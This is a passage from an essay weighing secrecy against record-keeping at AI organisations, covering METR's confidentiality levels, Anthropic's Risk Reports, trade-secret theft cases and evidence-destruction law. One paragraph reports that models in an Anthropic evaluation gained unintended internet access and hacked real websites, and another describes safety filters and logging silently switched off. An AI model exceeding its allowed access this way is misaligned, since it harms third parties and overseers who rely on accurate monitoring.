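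Some of MIRI's rules were still unclear after thousands of words of argument, although everyone involved may have been honest. A one-page memo listing what researchers could ask each other would have cleared up part of this without revealing any research.

### How power collects around memory

The arrangement that Taylor described gave one executive a good deal of power. If researchers can't ask each other about their work, only the executive can tell that two of them are solving the same problem. If the executive forgets to tell them, or prefers to keep them apart, neither will notice. Conjecture's coordinator was in a similar position, but Conjecture had a written policy and access lists that members could compare his decisions against.

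A person can gain this kind of standing without formal authority. Feynman taught himself to work out the last two numbers of a colleague's safe combination by turning the dial while the safe was open, and he kept a list of these numbers in his office. When someone was away and others needed a document, they came to him. He could open the safe in a few minutes, but he stayed in the room with a magazine for about twenty more and came out sweating so that nobody would guess how easy it was. He gained similar standing in a more serious setting at Oak Ridge, where the staff thought he was a genius because he told them facts that were basic knowledge at Los Alamos.

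Biosecurity has a related problem. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, supports a community working to prevent engineered pandemics. Some people close to that community complain that fear of information hazards has weakened its reasoning. Senior figures disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and they can't easily explain their judgments to newcomers without discussing the dangerous ideas themselves. Much of the community's growth has depended on one cautious funder, Open Philanthropy, whose staff have had little time for such conversations. Newcomers therefore defer to people whose reasons they haven't heard, and tend to settle on a few ideas that everyone regards as safe, such as protective equipment and germicidal ultraviolet light.

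Advocates who keep their reasons secret have trouble persuading anyone else. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and they last only about five years. To justify that expense, an advocate has to describe a pandemic bad enough to need them, but a detailed description may itself be hazardous. Outside experts who hear the request without the reasons become suspicious, and some have turned against the movement's biosecurity work.

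This criticism rests on conversations and impressions, and no one has measured whether the secrecy leads to worse decisions. Some of the silence also has ordinary causes, since writing things up takes time and funders worry about their public image and about offending future donors. But one proposed remedy, a written manual on what people may discuss, would directly affect who holds power, because newcomers could look up the rule and argue with it instead of having to find a senior person with time to explain it.

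### Leaks and candour

Defenders of secrecy can reply that none of this matters if the record leaks. A complete account of a dangerous method would help a thief as much as an investigator. Feynman's stories support them here too. At first Los Alamos kept its bomb documents in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and people could tip a cabinet backwards and pull papers out through a hole in the bottom. Edward Teller, one of the senior physicists, said at a meeting that he kept his most important secrets in his desk drawer instead. Feynman slipped out and emptied the drawer from underneath before the meeting ended.

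A record is useful only if people can read it, and people who read it frequently tend to make it easier to reach. After the war, the laboratory kept its documents in a vault with armed guards. Frederic de Hoffmann, who decided which of them the government could declassify, got tired of walking to the vault, so he had everything copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets near his office. Feynman guessed that the combination was a mathematical constant. He tried pi, which failed, and then *e*, which begins 2.71828. The first cabinet opened at 27-18-28, and the other eight had the same combination.

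The other objection is that people write less candidly when they expect someone to read their words later, which is sometimes called a chilling effect. An engineer may say "I think this test is worthless" over coffee and write "some limitations remain" in the minutes. A full record could then be a worse guide to what the team believed than the conversation it replaced.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Dissent at the Federal Reserve dropped after it published transcripts, not when it only kept them. In an anecdote Feynman tells, military censors read the letters between him and his wife, who was in hospital in Albuquerque, and she complained that it was hard to write with the censor looking over her shoulder. She kept writing, and spent her days inventing ways to annoy the censors, while Feynman learned exactly what they would let through. The rules let him complain about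 the administration, so he won a bet by describing a hole in the security fence, with its size and position, as an example of bad management.

Censorship may change how people write without stopping them from getting their meaning across. Similarly, staff might learn to phrase their doubts in minutes so that a friendly reader would understand them but a lawyer wouldn't. The record would then be harder to use, but still better than no record.

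Secrecy can also make people less candid. In 2018 MIRI reported that its researchers thought more freely once they knew that their discussions would stay private. Taylor, who had left the previous year, described being afraid to criticise MIRI and its circle. She also said that someone had discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion would make it come sooner. Both reports could be accurate, because the researchers at MIRI's retreats were trusted with confidential information, while Taylor knew almost nothing about the secret projects. A rule that lets insiders speak freely may make everyone else more careful.

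Some of the hesitation is useful, too. A director who would hate for the board to read his reasons for skipping a safety test may decide to run the test. But an engineer with a half-formed worry might not mention it at all if she had to put her name to it. She would probably mind less if she knew exactly who could open the file and when. The Fed's committee members and Feynman's wife had no such assurance, so we can't infer much from their experience about how freely she would write with it.

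## The case for a full record that few can open

People who favour a restricted record want the engineer to write down everything a reviewer might need, including half-formed worries, and to know exactly who can read it. They think the danger of leaks depends mostly on the number of readers and copies, so one well-guarded file adds little to the risk already posed by the people who know the secret, and it preserves details those people will forget.

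METR has published an unusually practical account of working this way. AI developers give METR access to unreleased models, and they would probably stop if METR leaked information about them. Testing a model produces transcripts, code and results, so METR can't avoid keeping records. To protect its clients, it has to restrict who can read those records, even among its own staff.

### How METR handles an unreleased model

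METR sorts information into six levels, from public information to information that only a few people inside the organisation can see. The levels cover its funding, policy work and relationships with AI companies as well as the models. Chat channels and documents have their level as a prefix, so nobody has to remember how sensitive a file is before forwarding it. Software also blocks anyone from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. The prefixes also show later readers how sensitive METR thought a document was.

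METR expects staff to use a model's animal codename in every conversation. Two researchers who both know which model they mean are still supposed to say "playful-panda" and to call its maker the playful-panda lab. People who drop the habit in private are more likely to say the real name by mistake in a café. The codename hides the model's identity from eavesdroppers and from a colleague who stumbles on a message. The discussion stays in writing, and a reviewer who knows what the codename stands for can follow all of it.

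METR lets only an evaluation's researchers open the model's output and their copy of the code. This keeps colleagues from learning about the model by accident and reduces what an intruder could take in a single break-in. The records are also very good evidence, because a reviewer with access can read what the model did and check which version of the code the researchers were running.

Conversation is harder to control. METR gives new staff one-to-one training in which they practise deflecting sensitive questions through live mock questioning, much as a commenter had suggested to Conjecture. Staff may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but they should avoid saying that a company has nothing close to a certain ability, since listeners might assume that METR had seen the company's unreleased models. METR also warns them about forecasting on public prediction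 markets where they may have inside knowledge. The training leaves little record, but it addresses leaks that file permissions can't prevent.

People often keep access they no longer need. METR makes most access changes as people join and leave projects, and catches the rest by periodically reviewing who can open what. If METR keeps the results, each review leaves a dated list of who had access, which an investigator tracing a leak would want early on.

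METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses and meets after them to work out what went wrong. A near-miss usually leaves no other trace, so without a log the weakness behind it can go unnoticed and unfixed. Many organisations would still be tempted not to keep one, because it lists their own failures. METR recognises staff who handle confidentiality carefully, which probably makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. If an organisation punished every slip, staff would report fewer of them and the organisation would learn less.

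These measures aren't foolproof, as the stray transcripts behind METR's public viewer showed. METR designed them mainly to prevent leaks. They also produce much of what a reviewer would need, but METR's account of them doesn't cover how long it keeps the material or who outside a project may demand to see it.

### Restricted projects at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was limiting staff to projects for which they had specific clearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays the report, calls this "information tenting". It gives the example of o1, which OpenAI developed under the codename Strawberry. People could discuss the model with the team only if they had access themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI,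 and the main worry was Chinese competitors copying the company's technology. Tenting determines who may talk about a project, but a board would still need the team to keep a written record.

OpenAI went further in August 2026 by pausing a significant number of research projects involving hacking or its Astra model until they could meet a tougher security standard (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A team that can't yet protect its files can stop work until it can, instead of continuing without files. This option is often missing from arguments about record-keeping.

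Anthropic is similarly cautious about publishing research. A staff member has said publicly that the company considers no field automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases. The staff member thought it would be irresponsible to detail what the company considers safe, so outsiders can't tell how strict the review is.

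Anthropic says more about how it handles its own risk assessments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in several versions. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and everyone with regular clearance receives a minimally redacted version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledges each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

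Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, lists one item in its contents only as "Appendix redacted". Readers don't learn what the appendix is about, but because they know it exists, a journalist or a regulator can ask about it, which they couldn't do with a conversation they didn't know had taken place. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a similar disclosure from August 2026. Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than its best public one.

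If 200 people can read a secret report, and each independently has a 99% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that none of them leaks it is about 13%. If each has a 99.9% chance, that figure rises only to about 82%. Anthropic presumably thinks it could tolerate a leak of these reports. Sharing them this way also provides a useful check, because Anthropic expects employees who have seen the full text to object if the public version leaves out something important. Instructions for training models much faster would need to be limited to far fewer readers.

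### A team of eight and a faster way to train

Suppose eight researchers are working on a method that makes it easier to inspect a model's reasoning, and they discover that it also cuts the cost of training by a third. This is realistic. The Stanford researchers who designed Hyena, an architecture meant to handle long texts with far less computation than competing architectures, credited earlier work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

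In a similar scenario, Conjecture suggested setting up a separate secret project to find out how dangerous the discovery was. The eight researchers could do this and still keep a full record by dividing it into a short decision note, which any board member may read, and a sealed technical annex. The note might contain the following.

- Date: 3 March. All eight members of Project Lantern met with the head of safety.
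- Decision: Continue the safety work. Publish nothing, and share nothing with other teams, before a review on 3 September.
- Reasons: The method has a side effect that could help careless developers build stronger models. We think it is large enough that a competitor would adopt it. We know of no other method that does the safety task as well.
- Dissent: One member wanted to stop, because she expects the company to exploit the side effect once more people hear of it. Another thought the effect was too small to justify secrecy.
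- Who knows: The eight members, the head of safety and the outside keyholder. Nobody who trains the company's commercial models.
- Annex: One file of 41 pages, sealed on 4 March.

The note leaves out training costs. A reader who learned that a method for inspecting models also made them cheaper to train would know where to start looking, which is the attention hazard Bostrom described. But if the note recorded only that the team "discussed the risks and decided to proceed", the board couldn't judge the decision. The team could find the right level of detail by showing a draft to a trusted researcher outside the project and asking what she would try first. If she gets close to the method, the draft is too specific.

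Even Conjecture thought people could separate an outline from the details. It considered adding someone to secret projects purely for emotional support. This person would know roughly what a project was about but not how it worked.

The dissenters should approve the wording of their own objections. Otherwise the project lead could reduce "we should stop" to "some concerns were raised".

The annex contains the details that the note leaves out, including the method, the measurements, the exact settings, where the code is, and the technical arguments on both sides. It should also include the team's original messages about the discovery, since a summary written afterwards tends to make a decision look tidier than it was. The team encrypts a single copy and gives the keys to the project lead and to someone outside the project, perhaps a lawyer or a director who doesn't report to the lead and gains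 nothing if the method is used.

The note can also include a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one word of the annex would change the string. A board member can't learn anything about the method from the hash, but an investigator who opens the annex two years later can use it to check that nobody has changed the file.

The arithmetic from Conjecture's policy gives a rough idea of how much this weakens secrecy. If each of the eight people is 95% reliable, the chance that none of them leaks is about 66%. Adding an equally reliable sealed file lowers that to 63%, and adding an outside keyholder as well lowers it to 60%. Including the head of safety would lower all three figures a little. These probabilities are hypothetical too, but they suggest that most of the risk of a leak comes from the eight people.

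At the September review, the team and the keyholders would ask whether anyone else has published the method, whether the safety work still needs it, and whether the access list is still right. Conjecture planned to have project leaders check their access lists every quarter, which may suit a fast-moving project better. If the method has become public, there is little reason to keep the annex sealed. If the project has ended and the method is still dangerous, the keyholders might destroy the code and settings but keep the measurements and arguments, which are less useful to a thief.

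Before destroying anything, both keyholders should sign a dated entry in the note and confirm that no complaint, lawsuit or investigation might need the material. The team should keep the note permanently, because without it nobody would know the annex had existed.

### What compartments hide

Suppose another team at the same company finds that this kind of inspection method gives false reassurance on larger models. It would warn the eight, but it doesn't know that Project Lantern exists. This is a milder form of what happened at Oak Ridge, where the people handling the uranium worked at a different site from the people who understood it. Even a perfectly kept annex could contain a mistake that someone on another team would have spotted quickly.

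METR reduces this problem by letting more of its staff see its methods, tasks and infrastructure than see information about particular models. People on several evaluations can then spot a flaw in a shared test. But if a researcher finds a bug in a secret copy of the code, she has to correct the common version without revealing which model exposed it. Teams could circulate warnings that describe a fault but not where it came from. Somebody also needs to look for connections across all the compartments, though that person would gain the kind of power Leahy had at Conjecture unless two people shared the job.

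Codenames work well while few people know them, but anyone who learns what one stands for can decode every message that uses it. Because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, someone who overhears that the playful-panda lab has postponed its launch by two weeks may also be able to guess the company from the news. Strawberry is now widely known to have been o1, so the name no longer disguises anything in an old file.

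A codename can also confuse people who are allowed to read the record. If the only people who remember what "playful-panda" meant have left, an investigator may have thousands of messages about a model she can't identify. The sealed annex is a sensible place to record what each codename refers to.

### Who holds the keys

The most serious weakness of a restricted record is that whoever controls access also controls the review. A director who ignored a warning can classify it as too dangerous for the board to see. He doesn't have to destroy anything, and he may sincerely believe he is protecting the public.

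Anthropic has tried to limit this. Staff can report breaches of its safety policy to more than one person, and at least one of them must be a board member if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also commits to documenting every complaint and what it finds, and to updating the board each quarter, even on complaints it couldn't substantiate. It recommends that companies whose AI could automate most of their research have internal controls strong enough to restrict even the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't.

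Such powers matter only if people use them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, but thezvi's blog commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Trust hadn't done so for the August 2026 report. He would have asked for one by the next report at the latest. He was impressed by how much Anthropic disclosed, but that depended on assuming the company hadn't silently left out the worst.

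A second keyholder is the obvious remedy inside an organisation. Requiring both keyholders to agree before anyone opens the annex makes leaks less likely, but it lets either of them block an investigation. Letting either open it alone prevents that, but secrecy then depends on both being trustworthy. It seems best to let either keyholder open the annex, with an automatic notice to the other, and to require both to agree before anyone alters or destroys it. A leader under suspicion then can't block a review or destroy the record alone, and a keyholder who reads it out of curiosity will have to explain why.

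The notice should also go into a log that neither keyholder can edit. METR already uses its central logging system to look for unauthorised access to data, and it escalates alerts that nobody has resolved within twelve hours. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have centralised records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. This would make it much harder to hide a reckless project, but it would also put a lot of sensitive material in one place. A system that looks for suspicious insiders might well also flag an employee who is gathering documents for a complaint.

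Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to help improve them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces this to a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers therefore had no flagged conversations to look at and had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the dangerous ones. This is a good reason to keep the underlying material as well as the alerts, and to check occasionally that the alerts still work.

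A complete record is also useless if nobody opens it. During one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. According to thezvi, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. An outside keyholder could be just as inattentive. A company could require the keyholder to open a few randomly chosen annexes each year and compare them with the notes the board has read. The access log would show whether the keyholder had opened them.

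## Whether keeping things unwritten prevents leaks

A rule against writing things down makes most sense if secrets usually leak through documents rather than through people. Otherwise, the team loses its record and gains little protection. The known leaks and thefts at AI companies give some evidence of which route is more common, although there are only a handful and most involve commercial secrets. Commercial secrets and dangerous information overlap, since a design for a better training computer is valuable to a rival and also helps anyone who wants to build stronger models carelessly.

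### A hacker in the staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, traces the details to an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The story relies on two unnamed people, and the Times was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, but OpenAI doesn't dispute the breach in its quoted replies.

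This is the best example in favor of keeping sensitive matters out of writing. The hacker stole written conversations from the forum, which would have contained much less worth stealing if the staff had talked in person.

The drawbacks would have been serious, though. In a forum, engineers can learn from discussions that nobody thought to invite them to, and new staff can read what the team argued about before they joined. Conjecture had a milder rule for information at its middle level, "private". It asked staff to keep such information off chat platforms except in fairly small, protected channels where they knew who was reading. Such channels would have limited what an intruder with one employee's account could see, but they wouldn't have stopped an intruder with an administrator's account.

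News of the breach also leaked, even though OpenAI's executives had announced it to staff aloud, at a company meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker hadn't taken any information about customers or partners, and they didn't inform the FBI. As far as they could tell, no foreign state was behind the theft. About fifteen months after the meeting, two people who knew about the incident described it to the New York Times.

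### Engineers who copied files

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's specialised AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. While still working at Google, Ding was setting up his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

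In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

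Chip designs and supercomputer software have to be written down, so a verbal-by-default rule could have stopped Ding only by stopping the work. A more obvious weakness is that he kept uploading files for about a year without being stopped. METR encrypts certain sensitive material so that only approved machines can decrypt it, which would make a copy in a personal account useless. An insider could still photograph the screen, but copying two thousand pages that way would be slow.

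Google could also have guarded part of the material more closely than the rest. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets. A company can probably monitor who opens a hundred documents and question anyone who copies a large share of them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made similar accusations against one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, who denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarises the complaint. By xAI's account, Li copied its secrets to his own devices on 25 July 2025, the same day he sold the second part of about $7 million in company stock. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On 11 August xAI noticed the copying during a routine review of its security logs, and it says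 that Li then confessed in a handwritten note.

If those dates are right, xAI found the copying through its logs after seventeen days, too late to prevent it but early enough to go to court before the end of the month. The case isn't evidence for or against writing decisions down, because a team can keep security logs whether or not it records its reasoning.

Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the material allegedly included xAI's "entire code base", which also has to be written down. Courthouse News reports that xAI accused another former employee of copying files that included a recording of a meeting at which Musk spoke. A team that relies on speech to avoid leaving a record therefore has to keep phones out of the room as well.

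Files can also end up in the wrong place without anyone stealing them, as the stray transcripts behind METR's public viewer did. Telling staff to talk instead of type wouldn't have helped, because METR's tests generate transcripts automatically.

### Knowledge that people carry with them

A researcher who leaves a company without copying anything still knows a great deal. xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI came to depend on such knowledge. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports that the amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in some of the training techniques Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted to learn xAI's secrets.

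Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in June 2026 and did not allow xAI to bring it again. She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and that a ruling for xAI could make them liable whenever they did. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

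The case therefore doesn't establish that anything leaked in the presentation. But every researcher who changes jobs has conversations of this kind, and a rule against documents doesn't restrict them. The rule may even make them slightly more dangerous, because members of a team that passes on its methods aloud get a lot of practice at explaining them.

A company can sometimes recover a file, but it can't recover what someone remembers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Lin signed that September, required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for examination, list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information, and return any paper notes. It also barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed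 that he no longer had any of its confidential information. An examiner can confirm this only for devices and accounts, so once the restriction ended, xAI would be relying on his confidentiality agreement and his conscience to protect anything he remembered.

The order can't guarantee that no other copy exists. Still, a company that acts quickly may recover a stolen file before anyone uses it, and it can at least find out what the file contained, so "a leak can't be undone" is a little too strong as a general argument against documents. After a careless conversation, the company often won't know that anything leaked.

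Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI is harder to classify. He managed a programme to keep future AI from causing serious harm. After the 2023 breach he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He says the company accused him of leaking other information to outsiders, and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns but they hadn't led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

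The Star's account does not specify what OpenAI thought he had leaked or whether it was in a document. If it was, a ban on writing would have left him with nothing to forward, but he could still have told the same people in person. A ban might also have discouraged the memo, which discussed weaknesses in OpenAI's security and was therefore also sensitive. A board that hears such a warning only in conversation can more easily forget it or later deny hearing it.

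Publicly known cases are a biased sample, so they are weak evidence against a verbal-by-default rule, even though the rule would clearly have reduced the damage only in the forum breach. Copying leaves logs, and prosecutors and companies bring the cases they can prove. If a researcher describes a training method to a friend over dinner, the company probably never finds out, so documents seem to account for a larger share of leaks than they do. Companies also keep quiet about break-ins, as OpenAI did for more than a year, which hides some thefts that a rule against writing might have prevented. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out, so counting known cases can't show how often secrets leave by each route.

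### Fewer readers or fewer documents

A simple calculation, extending the one Conjecture used to argue for short access lists, can show what the answer depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it at some point, and that an intruder has a chance *s* of getting into the place where the team stores its one document. If all these events are independent and *n* people know the secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ without a document and 1 − 0.99ⁿ(1 − *s*) with one.

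If thirty people have access to a document describing a dangerous training method, they could try to make a leak less likely by limiting access to eight of them, deleting the document, or doing both.

| People who know | No document | Document, *s* = 3% | Document, *s* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 10.5% | 31% |
| 30 | 26% | 28% | 45% |

If the store is well guarded, with a 3% chance that an intruder gets the document (*s* = 3%), cutting 22 people from the list lowers the risk of a leak from 28% to 10.5%, while getting rid of the document lowers it only to 26%. If the store is poorly guarded (*s* = 25%), getting rid of the document is better, because it leaves a risk of 26%, compared with 31% after cutting the list. The two measures are equally good when *s* is about 20%, which is also the chance that at least one of the 22 people would have talked.

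So a team with a well-guarded store should start by asking who really needs to know the secret, while a team with a poorly guarded one should start with what it has put there. Limiting the secret to eight people and writing nothing down gives the lowest risk of a leak, 7.7%, but the team can then easily lose the details and the reasons behind them. Keeping a record for those eight people in a well-guarded store adds just under three percentage points to the risk. That seems worth accepting to be able to check the work later, unless a leak would be catastrophic.

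The 20% threshold depends on how trustworthy people are. If each person has only a 0.1% chance of leaking, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the team should worry about its document first unless the store is excellent. If each has a 5% chance, it rises to about 68%, and almost any store is good enough that cutting the list matters more. A small team of very discreet people with careless file storage should therefore write less. Companies have limited ability to reduce the risk of leaks through hiring. Under federal and California law, for instance, OpenAI can't refuse to employ people because of their nationality, even if it fears foreign spies.

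Having a document may also make each reader more likely to leak. Ding could upload files he could never have recited, and people forward things to the wrong address. But in the example with eight people and a well-guarded store, each reader's chance of leaking would have to rise from 1% to about 3.3% before the team faced as much risk as thirty people with no document. An increase that large may be realistic if readers can make their own copies, but it is much less likely if they can open the file only on a machine that blocks copying and forwarding.

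The calculation also treats every leak as equally bad, which is probably its biggest fault. A thief who gets a document may learn exact settings that nobody would mention in conversation. Leaks from a group of eight people with a well-guarded document still do less damage on average than leaks from thirty people without one, until a theft of the document is about six times as damaging as a leak by one person. If the eight might also leak the document, their advantage disappears at about two and a half times.

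For a secret like the one Ding stole, the multiple could easily be higher than six, because two thousand pages on chips and networking software are worth far more to a competitor than anything an engineer could remember. Other secrets are short enough to say in a sentence, such as a team's interest in a published technique, which a remark in a bar gives away as completely as a file does. Conjecture admitted that ideas are very hard to keep track of and make secret.

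A ban on writing gives the most protection to detailed technical secrets, but engineers can't work on those without writing. It gives much less protection to secrets that fit into a sentence. The reasons for a decision usually fall between the two, because people can often explain why they went ahead without including the settings a thief would want.

How much harm a leak does also changes as AI improves. In 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else got hold of the company's latest technology. She was talking about that year's models, and a company shouldn't assume the same of its current ones. A given document, however, may become less valuable over time. An old training method loses its value to a thief once everyone uses something better, so a team that deletes the settings at that point removes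 a risk and loses little.

Nobody knows the true value of *s*, but a team can roughly estimate it by paying outsiders to try to break in. METR carries out security tests and audits at least once a year. Passing such a test doesn't show that the chance of a breach is as low as 3%, since a foreign intelligence service will try harder than a contractor. If the testers do get in, the team has good reason to keep new material out of the store until it fixes the weakness they used.

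## How courts separate security from the destruction of evidence

A team that deletes old training settings leaves less for a thief to take, but it may also be destroying evidence a court will want to see. An outsider can't easily tell whether the team meant to protect the information or to hide it from a court. A cautious laboratory and a company with something to hide might both use an encrypted app, set messages to disappear after a week, and limit their most sensitive conversations to a few people.

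American judges regularly have to distinguish security measures from the destruction of evidence, mostly in ordinary business disputes. Much of the relevant law appears in a brief in which OpenAI (2026) accuses Elon Musk's xAI of destroying evidence. The brief argues OpenAI's side, so it focuses on cases in which judges punished deletion, but the basic rules it quotes are standard.

### When the duty to preserve begins

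Companies may routinely delete most of their files until they have reason to expect a lawsuit. In *Lopez v. Kempthorne* (2010), a federal court in Texas held that the duty to preserve evidence arises when a party has notice that the evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it might be relevant to a future case. The duty can therefore begin well before anyone files a complaint, and it often begins earlier for the side that plans to sue, because that side is the first to know a lawsuit is likely.

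Suppose a safety team's chat automatically deletes messages after seven days. On 8 June an engineer writes there that a test of the company's medical model is unsound. On 10 June a hospital's lawyer writes to the company that the model gave dangerous advice and that the hospital may sue. The company must now turn off automatic deletion or copy the messages before the engineer's warning is deleted on 15 June. If the lawyer's letter had arrived on 20 June, the warning would already have been gone, and the company would probably have done nothing wrong unless it should have anticipated the lawsuit.

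The duty to preserve evidence covers material that already exists, and it generally doesn't require anyone to write down a conversation, although some statutes and regulations do require particular records. A rule like Conjecture's, under which staff talk instead of type, therefore avoids most of this area of law, whatever its motive. Opposing lawyers can still question people under oath about what they said, but they learn only what the witnesses remember and are willing to disclose.

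Moving work conversations to personal accounts may not protect them from disclosure in a lawsuit. In the *New York Times*' copyright case, OpenAI argued that it didn't control its employees' messages on X, because California law stops employers from requesting access to staff social media accounts. SDNY Blog reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang still granted part of the newspaper's request and required OpenAI and Microsoft to produce direct messages from their employees.

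### Why intent decides the penalty

Lawyers call the destruction or significant alteration of evidence "spoliation." When the evidence is electronic, a judge works through a series of questions under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e).

1. Should the party have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or expected?
2. Did it lose the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
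3. Can anyone restore or replace the information, for instance from a recipient's phone? If so, the rule provides no penalty.
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If it did, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the other side tell the jury about the gap.
5. Did the party act with the "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation"? Only then may the judge presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case by dismissing it or entering a default judgment.

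Intent matters this much because a missing message might have helped the side that lost it. If the medical company's IT department forgot to stop the timer, a jury has no good reason to assume that the lost messages were damaging. If the director read the hospital's letter and told staff to leave the timer running, a jury can fairly guess that he expected the messages to hurt the company. A federal court in Texas held in 2024 that once a judge finds this intent, the other side doesn't have to prove separately that the loss harmed it.

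People seldom announce that they are destroying evidence, so judges usually infer intent from the circumstances. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2020), a dispute over self-driving technology, a chief executive had introduced a disappearing-message app to his company and told staff they "better" use it. The judge imposed terminating sanctions, which decide a case without a trial. In a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the court quoted guidance that using such apps for relevant messages after the duty to preserve evidence has arisen "may be particularly problematic", wording that leaves room for an innocent explanation.

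Large companies with plenty of lawyers also fail to preserve evidence. During Google's litigation with the games company Epic, Judge James Donato called Google's failure to keep internal communications "deeply troubling", according to 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*.

### OpenAI's accusation against xAI

In August 2025, X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, claiming that they had unlawfully shut out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok, by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple and OpenAI deny this, as The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case* notes. On 2 February 2026, OpenAI asked the court to act against what it described as xAI's deliberate and systematic destruction of relevant documents.

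OpenAI's main evidence is a sworn declaration from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He described disappearing messages as "the default way to communicate within the company". John Hering, an investor in xAI and a friend of Musk, told him to follow this practice as soon as he joined. The former CFO used only Signal and XChat, X's messaging service, to discuss business with Musk, including strategy, finances and how Grok compared with its competitors. Musk set those messages to delete themselves within a week. The former CFO said xAI used email much less than any other company in his 25-year career.

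The finance chief also said that the more sensitive the information, the sooner executives' messages about it disappeared. He understood from his dealings with Musk that Musk preferred short auto-delete settings "to ensure that communications were not preserved". Musk and xAI already had another lawsuit pending against OpenAI, but the finance chief couldn't recall anyone at xAI telling him to keep documents for it.

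The finance chief now works for OpenAI, which is a good reason to treat his testimony with caution. But he was speaking under oath, and investigators could check much of his account against phones, app settings and his former colleagues' recollections. His testimony is more reliable about the settings than about Musk's reasons for choosing them.

OpenAI's lawyers cite his remark about sensitivity to argue that xAI's staff recognised which messages would matter in litigation and made those disappear soonest. But the sentence they quote mentions only sensitive information, and unpublished financial results are sensitive even if nobody sues. A careful security officer with no lawsuit in mind might also set the most sensitive messages to disappear soonest.

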